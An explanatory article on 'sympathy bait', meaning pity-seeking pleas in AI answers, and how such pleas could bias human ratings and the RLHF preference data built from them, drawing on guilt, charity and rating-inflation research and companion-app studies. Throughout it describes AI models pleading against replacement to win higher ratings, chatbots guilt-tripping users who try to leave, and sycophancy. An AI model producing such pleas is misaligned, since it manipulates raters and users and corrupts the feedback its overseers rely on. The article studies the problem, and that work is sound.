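# Sympathy bait in human ratings and its effect on the preference data used to train AI

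## What is sympathy bait, and how does approval become training data?

Sympathy bait is framing that invites pity, guilt or protective concern for the author of a piece of work without improving the quality people are judging. It matters for AI because companies train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, partly on human ratings of the models' answers. If people rate an answer higher because they feel sorry for the person or model that wrote it, the higher rating looks the same in the training data as one given for a better answer.

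Suppose someone asks why summer is warmer than winter, and a rater (a person who judges outputs, whether a paid annotator or a volunteer voter) sees two answers. Both correctly name the tilt of the Earth's axis as the cause, but both wrongly add that the Earth is closest to the Sun in July (it is closest in early January). One answer also ends with a plea: "I tried really hard on this. If my ratings stay low, I'm afraid they'll replace me." Two outputs like these, with the same substance and a single differing feature, form a matched pair. A rater who scores for accuracy or usefulness should give both answers the same mark, so if raters on average favour the one with the plea, the plea accounts for the difference.

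The definition doesn't depend on the author's motive or on whether the text is true. The author may be a freelancer who really is about to lose a contract, or a language model producing the kind of sentence that worried people write. Either way, the July error is still an error. The definition does depend on the task. In a short story about an anxious android, the same two sentences would be part of the work, and a rater could fairly judge them.

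### Whom the emotion is about

Several other kinds of framing look similar and can also raise ratings. Here are four endings for the same flawed answer about the seasons.

| Ending | Whom it concerns | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| "I tried really hard on this. If my ratings stay low, I'm afraid they'll replace me." | The author | Sympathy bait |
| "This confuses a lot of people, so don't feel bad if it hasn't clicked yet." | The reader | Warmth |
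| "What a sharp question. Your hunch about July is spot on." | The reader | Flattery and agreement |
| "I wrote this with a migraine and never checked the July date." | The author, and the reliability of the answer | Relevant hardship |

Warmth, meaning concern for the reader, is related to sympathy bait. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, took 3,667 message pairs from real conversations with chatbots, rewrote each chatbot reply in a warmer style with the same content, and trained five models on the rewrites. On factual and medical questions, the warmer models' error rates were about 7 percentage points higher than the originals' on average, and nearly 12 points higher when the user's message expressed sadness. Because the sadness in this experiment was the user's, the result doesn't show how people respond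 when a text's author is the one who is sad.

Sycophancy is telling people what they want to hear, through flattery or agreement, for example by praising poor work or endorsing a false belief. *Pander Score* (2026) measures the agreement part by tracking how far the confidence a model expresses in a claim moves with the stance implicit in the user's prompt. Among current flagship models, scores in ordinary conversation range from essentially zero for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to +28 for GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. A model could do perfectly on this test and still end every answer with the same plea, because a plea need not shift with the user's opinions, so a good score on it is no evidence that a model is free of sympathy bait.

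Tone can also win people over without agreement. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026), participants judged replies to people who had asked whether they were in the wrong, alongside more receptive rewrites of those replies. They tended to prefer the rewrites, even when they thought the asker was in the wrong. The preference was four to five times as strong for rewrites of human comments as for rewrites of model replies, perhaps because the model replies were already fairly receptive. This makes it a little more plausible that a plea could shift a rating even if the substance stayed the same, though the study tested openness towards the asker and nobody in it pleaded.

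A true statement of hardship is the awkward case, since its emotion, like that of sympathy bait, is about the author. The test is whether the statement helps anyone judge or use the work. From the migraine line a reader learns to check the July date, and a sensible rater might give some credit for the warning. Cut the line down to "I wrote this with a migraine" and the useful half is gone. (Emotional appeals can be legitimate in other ways too, as when someone asks for help and the hardship is the reason to give it.)

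### Four ways to record approval

Developers receive ratings as approval signals, which are any recorded signs that a person liked an output. All of these signals leave out information that would help developers tell when a plea for sympathy influenced the rating.

A star rating scores one output on its own. Customers leave star ratings in app stores and on freelance platforms, and hired raters give similar scores. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, labellers scored each output's overall quality from 1 to 7 and filled in eleven yes-or-no fields about it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) lists all eleven. They cover invented facts, sexual content, harmful advice and whether the output expresses an opinion, among other things, but none covers appeals to the labeller's feelings. A labeller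 might have ticked "inappropriate for customer assistant" for a plea, but only after noticing it and deciding that it was a fault. The overall score doesn't include a reason, so it can't show whether a labeller gave a 5 for accuracy or out of pity.

A thumbs-up is cruder still, since it gives only one bit of information. Signals like this, which come from users instead of hired raters, are called user feedback. Most users never press anything, and their silence could mean that they were content, were bored or had left. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied a similar signal, the heart that users of Meta's chatbot can attach to a message. About 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received one. The hearts clustered in certain kinds of conversation, such as personal writing and bonding with the AI. Users often left them to end a chat on a good note,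 so some hearts presumably had more to do with saying goodbye than with the answer.

Most training relies on a choice between two answers. Hired raters make these choices, as do ChatGPT users who see two replies side by side and volunteers on Arena, a public site for comparing models. Some interfaces also record how strongly the rater prefers the winner, on a scale of five or eight points, but developers commonly keep only which answer won. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a textbook chapter on collecting such judgments, that the winner is only better than the alternatives on the screen. Both answers can be wrong, as they are in the example about the seasons.

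A collection of these judgments is called preference data. Public datasets typically contain the prompt, the two answers, the label and often a timestamp. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, note that these datasets usually omit the rater's state of mind, workload and recent exposure to other material. They describe a label as "a situated record of comparative judgment" rather than a direct measure of quality. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so a small push from pity could easily pass as an ordinary difference of opinion.

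An engagement metric measures continued use, such as minutes spent or messages sent. Users generate this data without meaning to judge anything, and it doesn't necessarily reflect approval, although developers often read it that way. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an account of a ChatGPT update the company had to withdraw, lists usage patterns among the measures the company checks when it tries a new model on a small group of users. Approval and continued use tend to go together. Han and colleagues found that a rise of 10 percentage points in a new user's share of hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week.

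De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Uğuralp (2025) observe in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* that companion apps achieve session lengths that rival those of gaming platforms but lose many of their users in the long run. They examined 1,200 real farewells on such apps and describe emotionally loaded messages that appear just as the user tries to leave. Ten extra minutes count the same towards session length whether the user stays out of guilt or interest. These messages are closer to sympathy bait than flattery is, but they prolong a conversation, and the study does not show how a plea affects anyone's judgment of a piece of work.

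### From ratings to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that a second model predicts people will prefer. InstructGPT set the standard recipe, which has three steps.

1. **Initial fine-tuning.** OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote examples of good answers. The company trained GPT-3, which until then could only continue a text, to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
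2. **Fitting a reward model.** For some 33,000 prompts, labellers ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. OpenAI then fitted a reward model to the comparisons: a model that takes in a prompt and an answer and gives out a single number, the predicted human preference.
3. **Training against the reward.** The fine-tuned model wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This step used no new human labels. A penalty for straying from the fine-tuned model held the process back.

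Optimisation pressure is how strongly training pushes a model towards high scores and away from its starting behaviour. A weaker penalty for departing from that behaviour increases the pressure.

The link between comparisons and scores is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the Bradley–Terry model puts the probability that a person prefers A at

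$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If answers A and B have equal scores, there is a 50% chance that the person prefers A. If A scores 0.2 higher, the chance is 1/(1 + e<sup>−0.2</sup>), or 55%, and if A scores 2 higher, it is 88%. Only the gap counts, so adding ten points to every answer doesn't change these probabilities.

Fitting a reward model means using the formula in reverse, to work out scores from choices. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. In practice, this means minimising the negative logarithm of the probability above, averaged over all the comparisons. If 55 of every 100 raters pick the answer about the seasons that ends in a plea, the best fit for that pair scores that answer 0.2 higher, and the formula has no term for why they chose it. In a 2026 lecture, *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*,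 Lambert makes the general point that one number has to reflect helpfulness, honesty, tone and length, as well as the annotator's psychology and the design of the interface.

RLHF is now only one part of how companies finish a model. Lambert's RLHF Book describes many rounds of training that also include reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. A plea doesn't raise the score on those tasks, because a program checks only whether the answer is correct. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, so any preference for pleas in that data affects the model directly. Human feedback can also come from users instead of hired raters. In April 2025, OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT as an extra reward in an update that it later withdrew for sycophancy. The company thinks the addition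 probably contributed to the problem.

### The three links

Something close to the whole sequence has happened with affection. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on the hearts, then optimised a language model against it. When they optimised too hard, the language model kept closing with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" People had rewarded fond goodbyes, the reward model had evidently learned this preference, and the language model produced more of them. Because this example involves warmth towards the reader, each step still needs its own evidence for sympathy bait.

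For sympathy bait to affect preference data, pleas have to shift raters' judgments in a consistent direction on average. If half of all raters score a response higher because the AI mentions being replaced, and the other half feel manipulated and score it lower, the effects cancel. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make the same distinction in their hypothesis about distressed raters, for which they offer no new data. The effect of random errors shrinks as a company collects more labels, but a bias that raters share remains.

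A reward model can learn to favour pleas for sympathy only if people compare pairs of answers in which one pleads and the other doesn't. A comparison in which both answers plead carries almost no information about pleading. Developers prefer to collect comparisons on outputs from the model they are training, or a closely related one, so a model that hardly ever pleads will produce hardly any useful examples.

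**The trained model produces more pleas.** Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that a model already shows occasionally, so a chatbot that never pleads while it is being scored may never start, even if the reward model is clearly biased towards pleas. The score advantage must also outweigh the penalty for drifting from the starting model and any rewards that discourage pleading, such as one for a professional tone. How much a small advantage grows depends on the optimisation pressure.

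## Why would feeling sorry for someone raise the rating they get?

There are two reasons to expect pleas to raise ratings on average. Sympathy makes people want to help, and giving a high rating is an easy way to do so. A low rating can also hurt whoever receives it, so giving one is unpleasant even when the work deserves it.

A rater's wish to help and reluctance to do harm often go together, but they depend on different things. The wish to help starts with a feeling about the author, which a plea can create. Reluctance to do harm can arise without a plea, as long as the rater believes that the score matters to someone. Most of the evidence on the wish to help comes from charity research, and the best evidence on reluctance comes from an online labour market. Researchers in neither area added a plea to a piece of work and measured the effect on its score, so the evidence about sympathy bait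 is indirect.

### The wish to help

Psychologists have mostly studied this wish through donations. The best-known finding, the identifiable victim effect, is that people give more to one specific person in need than to many people described only by statistics. When a child known as Baby Jessica fell into a well in Texas in 1987, the public donated more than $700,000.

Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Sympathy and callousness*, tested the effect and a possible way to reduce it. They paid 121 people at a university in Pennsylvania five dollars each for an unrelated survey, then handed them a letter inviting them to give some of the money to Save the Children. Some letters listed facts about hunger in Africa, such as the three million children affected by food shortages in Malawi. Others had a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali, and a few lines about her. People gave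 $1.17 on average after reading the statistics and $2.83 after reading about Rokia.

Half of the participants had first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific individuals than to statistics. The lesson reduced the average gift to Rokia to $1.36 but hardly changed the average gift in response to the statistics, which was $1.26. The lesson didn't significantly change how upset or sympathetic people said they felt. Perhaps they still felt sorry for Rokia but gave the feeling less weight.

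Three further experiments gave consistent results. Telling participants that people give less to statistical victims, rather than more to identifiable ones, made no difference. Adding the statistics to Rokia's letter cut the average gift from $2.38 to $1.43. People who had just solved arithmetic problems gave her significantly less than people who had just described their feelings. These results suggest that sympathy is strong but that a little deliberate thought weakens it, which would help anyone who wants careful raters.

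Later evidence for the original effect is weak. Each group in the first experiment had only about 30 people. In 2016, Lee and Feeley pooled 41 effects from 22 experiments and found a correlation of just 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The largest of those experiments had 12,802 participants and a correlation of 0.004. Maier, Wong and Feldman later reanalysed the same collection, correcting for journals' tendency to favour positive results, and found a correlation of 0.002.

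They also ran a new version of the Rokia experiment. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, the entry for the original study in an online atlas of replications, lists this attempt as failed. Identifying the victim explained 0.0% of the variation in donations, and the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval was 0.3%. Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth*, a blog post about the statistical correction, argues that the method can pull a real effect towards zero twice, through its assumptions about likely effect sizes and through the weight it gives to there being no effect. That objection doesn't apply to the new experiment or to the uncorrected figure of 0.05.

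The more recent *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* reports several experiments in which a picture or description of a child made people feel more without making them willing to donate more. In one, participants read either an account of a hospital's work or a personal letter from the parents of a child with cancer. Those who read the letter felt more emotion but offered less money. A plea could likewise make a rater feel sorry for someone without changing the score.

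Sympathy might raise ratings more easily than donations, because an extra star costs the rater nothing. But raters usually have instructions to judge the work, whereas nobody asks donors to be impartial, so sympathy might instead affect raters less. A name and a photograph failed to raise donations, but asking for pity might still work, since someone who pleads does more than identify themselves and often tells the reader what would help.

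### Guilt, and whether stronger appeals backfire

Sympathy bait is more like a guilt appeal, a message designed to make people feel guilty so that they will act. A line like "If my ratings stay low, I'm afraid they'll replace me" similarly implies that the outcome depends on the reader.

*When guilt works* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2023) pooled 26 studies, with 7,512 participants, that compared a guilt appeal with a neutral control. The average effect was 0.19 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.28). With an effect of that size, a random person who saw a guilt appeal would show more of the desired response than a random person who didn't about 55% of the time. The appeals had a larger effect on how guilty people felt (0.46) than on what they did (0.16).

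The average hides large differences between kinds of appeal, again in standard deviations:

| Feature of the appeal | Effect with it | Effect without it |
|---|---|---|
| Blames the audience for the suffering | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| Suggests a way to make amends | 0.22 | −0.20 |
| Tells a story | 0.32 | 0.15 |

Timing also matters. When researchers measured the response immediately, the effect was 0.21. After more than a week it had vanished.

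Typical sympathy bait would fit this list well. It describes the author's hardship without blaming the rater, and it offers an obvious remedy that the rater can act on within seconds. Still, these comparisons are fairly rough. Only three of the studies left out a way to make amends, and the advantage of including one was no longer statistically significant once Peng and colleagues controlled for the other features. The penalty for blaming people became only borderline significant. Their formal tests showed no sign of publication bias, but the four unpublished studies averaged 0.01, against 0.22 for the published ones, so 0.19 could be too high.

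An earlier review by Xu and Guo, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of Guilt on Health-Related Attitudes and Intentions*, reached a far larger figure, a correlation of 0.49 across eight studies. Peng and colleagues object that several of those studies varied something other than guilt. Their estimate for health messages is about zero, though it is based on only two studies. The smaller general estimate seems the better guide for a plea in a rating task.

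Stronger guilt appeals make people angrier without persuading them more. *Guilt Appeals in Persuasive Communication* (Turner and Rains, 2021) found that more intense appeals produced both more guilt (a correlation of 0.29) and more anger (0.24), but the amount of guilt they aroused didn't predict how far they changed attitudes or intentions. Turner and Rains also tested whether guilt helps persuasion up to a point and then harms it, and found no such pattern.

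Some evidence suggests that guilt appeals can backfire. Peng and colleagues describe an older analysis by O'Keefe in which more explicit guilt appeals were less persuasive (−0.26), though it covered only five studies. The Chronicle of Philanthropy describes an experiment in which 250 British consumers watched charity advertisements. The ads that relied more on guilt, with starving children and dramatic language, made viewers think less of the advertisers and doubt their commitment to the cause. According to Scientific American's *Guilt-Tripping for the Public Good Often Achieves Its Intended Result*, guilt works when it doesn't provoke resistance. In that article, persuasion researcher Robin Nabi suggests that people are more receptive to a message about what "we" should change than one about what "you" should change.

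Anger probably matters more in rating than in fundraising. Someone who resents a charity's advertisement can still care about the children in it, but a rater who resents a plea is scoring the author who made it. A mild plea might therefore raise the average score, while a heavy-handed one might divide the raters and not raise the average.

### When a low rating hurts someone

There is much stronger evidence for reluctance to do harm, and it comes from actual ratings. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2019) studied a large online labour market where employers hire freelancers for work such as programming, design and data entry. When a contract ends, the employer writes a comment and scores the worker from one to five on criteria such as skills, quality and punctuality. Future employers can see the results.

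The share of contracts that earned a perfect five stars rose from 33% to 85% over a period given in the paper as six years, although its data run from 2007 to 2016. The average score rose from 3.74 at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016. Scores also rose over time in all four other marketplaces for which the researchers could get data, including a home-sharing site and a rival labour market.

To separate better work from lower standards as causes of the rising scores, the researchers used employers' written comments as a second measure of satisfaction, one less likely to drift. They trained a statistical model on early reviews to predict the star score from the text, then applied it to later reviews. By 2016, the comments would have earned an average of 4.25 stars by the standards of the earliest reviews, but the actual average was 4.86. Since the scores had started at 3.96, about 68% of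 the rise came from lower standards. When the researchers trained the model on more reviews from a longer period, the estimate fell to 57%.

A simpler check gave a similar answer. The researchers compared the scores that accompanied 7,300 pairs of identical sentences, such as "would hire again" or "would not recommend", in reviews from 2008 and 2015. The same words came with 0.11 more stars in 2015, about 52% of the total rise between those years. All of these estimates could be too low, because praise inflates too. Employers may now write "great" where they used to write "good".

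From April 2013, the platform asked employers whether they would hire the same freelancer again, and told them that neither the worker nor future employers would see the answer. About 15% said "probably not" or "definitely not", yet in the same period fewer than 4% gave three stars or less in public. Four stars or more came from 28.4% of those who answered "definitely not" and about 69% of those who answered "probably not". Employers essentially never praised a worker in private and then gave a bad public score.

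### Why scores keep rising

Filippas and colleagues explain this with a model in which honest criticism has a price. It works as follows.

1. Some workers are strong and the rest are weak. A strong worker does a good job with probability $q_H$ and a weak one with the lower probability $q_L$. Employers can't tell them apart in advance, but they know that a share $\theta$ of all workers are strong.
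2. After a good job, the employer always gives a good rating. After a bad job, the employer can tell the truth or give a good rating anyway.
3. The next employer sees the rating, updates the odds that the worker is strong and pays what the work should be worth on average. A bad rating therefore costs the worker some pay, $\Delta w$.
4. Telling the truth has some benefit to the employer, $b$, such as the satisfaction of being honest. But employer $i$ also bears a fraction $c_i$ of the worker's loss, whether as guilt, complaints or lost goodwill. The employer hides a bad job when

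$$b \le c_i\,\Delta w$$

The pay penalty in turn depends on how honest employers are. If $p$ is the share who report bad jobs truthfully and $k$ is the chance that a random worker does a bad job, then

$$\Delta w = \frac{\theta(1-\theta)(q_H-q_L)^2}{k - p k^2}$$

Suppose half of all workers are strong, and that strong workers do a good job 90% of the time and weak ones 50%. Then 30% of jobs are done badly. If a good job is worth 1 and every employer is honest, a bad rating leaves the worker 0.19 worse off than a good one. Now suppose the benefit of honesty is 0.08, and that $c_i$, the weight an employer puts on the worker's loss, varies evenly across employers from 0 to 1. In equilibrium, only about half of disappointed employers tell the truth, so about 15% of jobs earn a bad rating instead of 30%. If every employer felt the worker's loss strongly enough, nobody would give a bad rating.

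The model doesn't include pleas from workers, but a plea could be represented as an increase in the share of a worker's pay penalty that the employer feels. At the balance point in this example, the penalty for a bad rating is about 0.16. An employer who feels 40% of it is 0.06 worse off for giving an honest bad rating, and still gives one. If a sad story raises that share to 60%, the employer would be 0.09 worse off, and gives a good rating instead. A worker who says that one more bad review will end their career also raises the employer's estimate of the penalty itself.

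The formal model explains why scores end up too high better than it explains why they keep climbing. Filippas and colleagues argue verbally that the meaning of each score shifts. As two-star ratings become rare, getting one becomes more damaging, so employers avoid giving them, and then the same happens to three stars. But the equations allow only two ratings, and in them the penalty shrinks as honesty declines, because a good rating that everyone receives is no longer worth much. The smaller penalty slows the decline in honesty. The escalation from one star to the next is plausible, but only the verbal argument supports it.

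### What happened when private scores became public

By March 2015, employers were giving private ratings on a scale from 0 to 10, and the average had been falling even as their public scores for the same contracts slowly rose. That month the platform created a natural experiment by announcing that it would publish an average of these private ratings on each worker's profile. To keep individual ratings anonymous, it would update the average only after five new ones had come in.

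Private scores began to rise straight away, while the tone of the written comments stayed roughly constant. Relative to what the comments predicted, scores rose by an average of 0.13 points over the following months. The rise was about the same when the researchers compared each employer's scores only with that employer's own earlier scores, so it didn't come from kinder employers joining the site. Part of the rise was immediate, and the rest built up at about 0.011 points a month. At that pace the average would reach the top of the scale in about seven years, although public scores had slowed as they neared the top and private scores might too.

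The change was small, and fear of retaliation should have played little part in it, because a worker normally couldn't tell which employer had given which score. Filippas and colleagues think guilt is a better explanation, and that employers became kinder when their scores could harm someone. They cite a study of Airbnb that fits this view. The site began hiding reviews until both sides had submitted theirs, so neither side could answer a bad review with another, yet the share of five-star ratings fell by only 1.5 percentage points.

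Workers may also have asked for good scores once the private scores counted. In a survey, 20% of the platform's employers said they had felt pressure to leave more positive public feedback. Some of that pressure may well have been sympathy bait, but workers and employers communicate largely through private messages that the researchers couldn't see. The data therefore show that people give higher scores when scores have consequences for a person, but not how much of this is due to pity. *Reputation inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2022), the published version of the work, says only that the usefulness of ratings "can deteriorate" over time, whereas the earlier version said that it does.

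### The same essay, with more compassion for its author

Freelancers' work varies from job to job, so a cleaner test would keep the work the same and change only how the rater feels about its author. *Lying Because We Care* (Lupoli, Jampol and Oveis, 2017) came close to this. Participants evaluated a poorly written essay in private, then gave feedback to the writer. The researchers induced compassion for the writer in some participants and neutral feelings in others. Those who felt compassion inflated their feedback more, relative to their private evaluations.

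In a second study, people who were generally more compassionate also gave more inflated feedback. In both studies, a stronger desire to spare the writer emotional harm explained part of the link. In a third study, the compassion people felt had nothing to do with whoever would benefit from a lie. It made them more likely to lie to earn money for a charity but not for themselves, so compassion evidently didn't just make people careless about the truth.

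Lupoli and colleagues' finding is the closest of these to sympathy bait, since the quality of the essay stayed the same and the compassion was for its author. But they measured the gap between what people thought of the essay and what they were prepared to tell its writer. The participants' earlier evaluations show that they had noticed its faults. A rater whose scores go to a company and never reach the author may not face the same awkwardness as these participants or a teacher returning an essay.

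### Would annotators do the same?

People who rate AI outputs for a living usually have no reason to think that a low score hurts anyone. In Filippas and colleagues' model, the penalty $\Delta w$ would then be zero, and even a slight preference for honesty would produce honest ratings. The best comparison is probably the private question they studied, which employers answered before the platform published the results. Employers knew the answers were only for the platform's internal use, and they were much franker than in public. Ratings of products and films, which seldom hurt a person, also show lower averages and a wider spread, and some have fallen over time. So the effect that inflated freelancers' scores should be weak in ordinary annotation.

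An output can still make a low rating seem harmful, however. Filippas and colleagues cite research on a travel website where hotels started replying to bad reviews. Fewer guests then left bad reviews, though the hotels hadn't improved. Filippas and colleagues suspect that some reviewers found the replies embarrassing, or realised that a bad review hurts a real person. "If my ratings stay low, I'm afraid they'll replace me" does something similar to an annotator by presenting the AI as a victim of low ratings.

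A plea for sympathy has to be at least slightly believable to the annotator, and it is unclear whether people believe one written by a machine. The victim may not have to be human. In Peng and colleagues' review, guilt appeals about non-human and other unusual victims had an average effect of 0.27, against 0.15 for appeals about human strangers. Many of the appeals in that review were about the environment, though, and worrying about a polluted river is different from worrying about a chatbot's job.

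Sympathy could also raise a rating without the annotator holding any belief about the rating's consequences. Small and colleagues connect their findings to the idea that people use their feelings as information when they judge how much something is worth. An annotator who feels tender towards an answer might simply think it is better, with no intention of helping anyone. This explanation would apply to annotation more easily than guilt about doing harm, but the evidence for it is weaker because the donation experiments have replicated poorly.

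Annotators often choose between two answers, and seeing them side by side may reduce sympathy. Small and colleagues describe an experiment by Kogut and Ritov in which people saw a single identified victim, a group, or both. Those who saw only the single victim gave more than those who saw only the group. Those who saw both gave similar amounts to each, and fewer of them gave anything. A thoughtful annotator might also realise that both answers often come from the same model, so choosing the one with the plea helps nobody.

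But a choice between two answers also makes it easy to give in to pity. An employer who gives five stars for bad work has to say something false, while an annotator with two equally good answers can honestly pick the one with the plea. In the model's terms, $b$ is close to zero, so a feeling too weak to turn two stars into four could still settle the choice. If pleas affect annotators at all, the effect should be largest in near-ties and smallest where one answer is plainly wrong.

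## Do people respond to pleas from a machine?

People do respond to pleas from machines, though often without liking the machine any better. In one experiment, people sent more messages to a chatbot after it begged them not to leave. In another, almost a third of people left a robot on after it said it was scared of being switched off. But when a different group read the chatbot's plea and judged the app behind it, they were much more inclined to quit the app. The plea would therefore raise an engagement metric but might lower approval ratings.

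These pleas concern the machine itself, so they are closer to sympathy bait than a charity's appeal for a hungry child is. They differ from sympathy bait in that the pleas were for company or electricity, and nobody was rating the machines' work.

### How companion apps answer a goodbye

The most detailed evidence comes from De Freitas and colleagues' 2025 study of companion apps, which are chatbots that offer friendship or romance. They first held 200 short conversations on each of six apps, trading four messages with the chatbot before sending a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". Two coders then read the final replies and marked any that tried to manipulate the user into staying.

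On five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies were manipulative. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz, with Character.ai, Replika and Talkie in between. The sixth app, Flourish, focuses on mental health and wellness, and none of its 200 replies was manipulative. The coders sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics.

| Tactic | What the reply does | Share of manipulative replies |
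|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | Suggests that the user is leaving too soon | 34% |
| Emotional neglect | Implies that leaving hurts the chatbot | 21% |
| Pressure to respond | Asks questions that seem to demand an answer | 20% |
| Fear of missing out | Hints at something worth staying for | 16% |
| Restraint | Describes the user as physically unable to leave | 13% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if the user had said nothing | 3% |

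The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used several tactics. Only emotional neglect is plainly sympathy bait. It appeared in 79 of the 1,000 replies from the five apps, or about 8%, so the 37% figure is much too high as a measure of sympathy bait in these replies.

Even some of those 79 may be doubtful cases. On three of the apps, the researchers talked to popular characters, and a character written as a jealous lover is playing its part when it pleads. The audit also can't show whether such replies came from developers' instructions or from training. The replies also depend on users saying goodbye, and in a preliminary study of three apps, only about a quarter of users did so before leaving.

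### Begging people to stay

To find out whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a companion chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4. A pop-up then told them to say goodbye, and Jessie gave one of six replies, chosen at random. Participants could then end the conversation by clicking a prominent button, or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. The researchers paid a small bonus for the extra minutes but didn't mention it beforehand, so it gave nobody a reason to stay.

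One group got a polite farewell that wished them a calm and peaceful day. Another group read, "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" The second message is an almost pure example of sympathy bait because it contains only a plea for concern.

The plea had a modest effect. People who read it sent an average of 0.93 further messages, compared with 0.23 after the polite farewell, and stayed for 42 seconds instead of 16. All five manipulative replies in the experiment had a significant effect (the researchers didn't test ignoring the goodbye), but the plea had the smallest on every measure. The most effective reply was "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." It drew 3.60 messages and kept people for 98 seconds. Relative to the polite farewell, it added nearly five times as many messages as the plea did.

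De Freitas and colleagues then asked participants how much guilt, anger, curiosity and enjoyment they had felt when they read Jessie's reply. Their mediation analysis checked whether a message changed a feeling and whether people with more of that feeling also stayed longer or wrote more. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained the effect of any of the five tactics. Anger explained part of the increase in messages and words for all five, but not the extra time. Curiosity explained much of the unfinished sentence's effect. The plea had the opposite effect through curiosity, and the researchers suspect that its neediness put people off.

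They also read about 50 conversations per tactic in which the participant had written back at least once. Among those who had read the plea, 54% answered politely, 21% pushed back and 2% showed curiosity. One participant, after several emotional appeals, told Jessie "You have been more than enough". Another wrote "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". Across all the tactics, three-quarters of those who wrote back said again that they were leaving, so much of the extra engagement consisted of repeated goodbyes.

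The finding about guilt is easy to over-read because the questions covered remorse about trying to leave and the wish to apologise for it, but not pity or tenderness, which people can feel without feeling at fault. Participants also gave their ratings after the chat had ended, and a mediation analysis rests partly on correlations, so the experiment provides stronger evidence that the plea prolonged conversations than it does about why. People who had no wish to stay still didn't want to be rude. This politeness looks like a mild form of the reluctance that stops employers from giving freelancers bad scores.

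### More messages, less approval

A separate experiment by the same researchers measured what people thought of the tactics. They asked 1,137 other American adults to imagine using an app from a fictional company, then showed them a short exchange in which the user says "I'm going to head off now" and the AI replies. The five manipulative replies were the same as before, but the neutral one, "Okay. That's all for now," was cooler than the earlier version. Participants rated how likely they would be to stop using the app and to speak badly of it, each on a 100-point scale.

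The table shows results from both experiments. The messages and seconds come from the live chats with Jessie, and the last two columns come from the people who only read an exchange.

| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intent to quit | Intended negative word of mouth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 | 35 |
| Emotional neglect (the plea) | 0.93 | 42 | 70 | 62 |
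| Premature exit | 0.98 | 43 | 48 | 39 |
| Pressure to respond | 1.46 | 55 | 60 | 52 |
| Restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 74 | 67 |
| Fear of missing out | 3.60 | 98 | 43 | 36 |

The plea raised intent to quit from 46 to 70 and intended negative word of mouth from 35 to 62. Readers also thought the company deserved a lawsuit more (31, compared with 17 for the neutral reply). Only the restraint message, in which the chatbot grabs the user's arm, provoked a worse reaction.

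So the same plea can raise engagement and lower approval. A developer who looked only at messages sent would consider it an improvement, but one who asked users for their opinion would probably remove it. The plea gained the least engagement and caused nearly the largest loss of approval, while the unfinished sentence gained the most engagement with no measurable loss. A company that tracked both measures would have good reason to drop the plea and keep the unfinished sentence.

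If raters react as these readers did, blatant sympathy bait should lower the scores they give. Feeling manipulated most consistently explained the hostile reactions, which suggests that pleas do worst when people see them as a tactic. By August 2026 the researchers had added a related result. According to the abstract for a talk by De Freitas, in HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), perceived manipulative intent suppresses curiosity-driven engagement. A subtler plea might go unnoticed and so avoid the penalty, but the researchers tried only one wording, which was not subtle.

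This result may not apply to ratings. The readers weren't in the conversation, and it's easier to disapprove of a plea addressed to somebody else. They only said they would quit an imaginary app, and people often keep using products they complain about. They were also judging an app and its maker, whereas a rater scoring an explanation of the seasons might dislike the plea and still give the explanation the mark it deserves.

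Some evidence suggests that people who received the messages themselves felt the same way. After the live experiment, a participant posted a screenshot of Jessie's farewell on Reddit. Several commenters, including some other participants, called the chatbot "clingy", "whiny" or "possessive".

### Months instead of minutes

A 15-minute chat with a stranger is a poor test of guilt, because guilt usually depends on an existing bond. De Freitas and colleagues expected guilt to matter little for that reason. They ran another experiment, with 1,160 people, that compared five-minute chats with 15-minute ones and found no difference in how well manipulation worked. But it used only the fear-of-missing-out message, which relies on curiosity and so doesn't need a relationship to work.

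De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, argues that pleas should affect committed users much more strongly. The argument draws on attachment theory, which holds that people have one system of motives for seeking comfort and another for giving it. A companion app engages the first by comforting its users and the second by seeming distressed. A user who leaves a distressed app therefore loses a source of comfort and abandons something that appears to need help.

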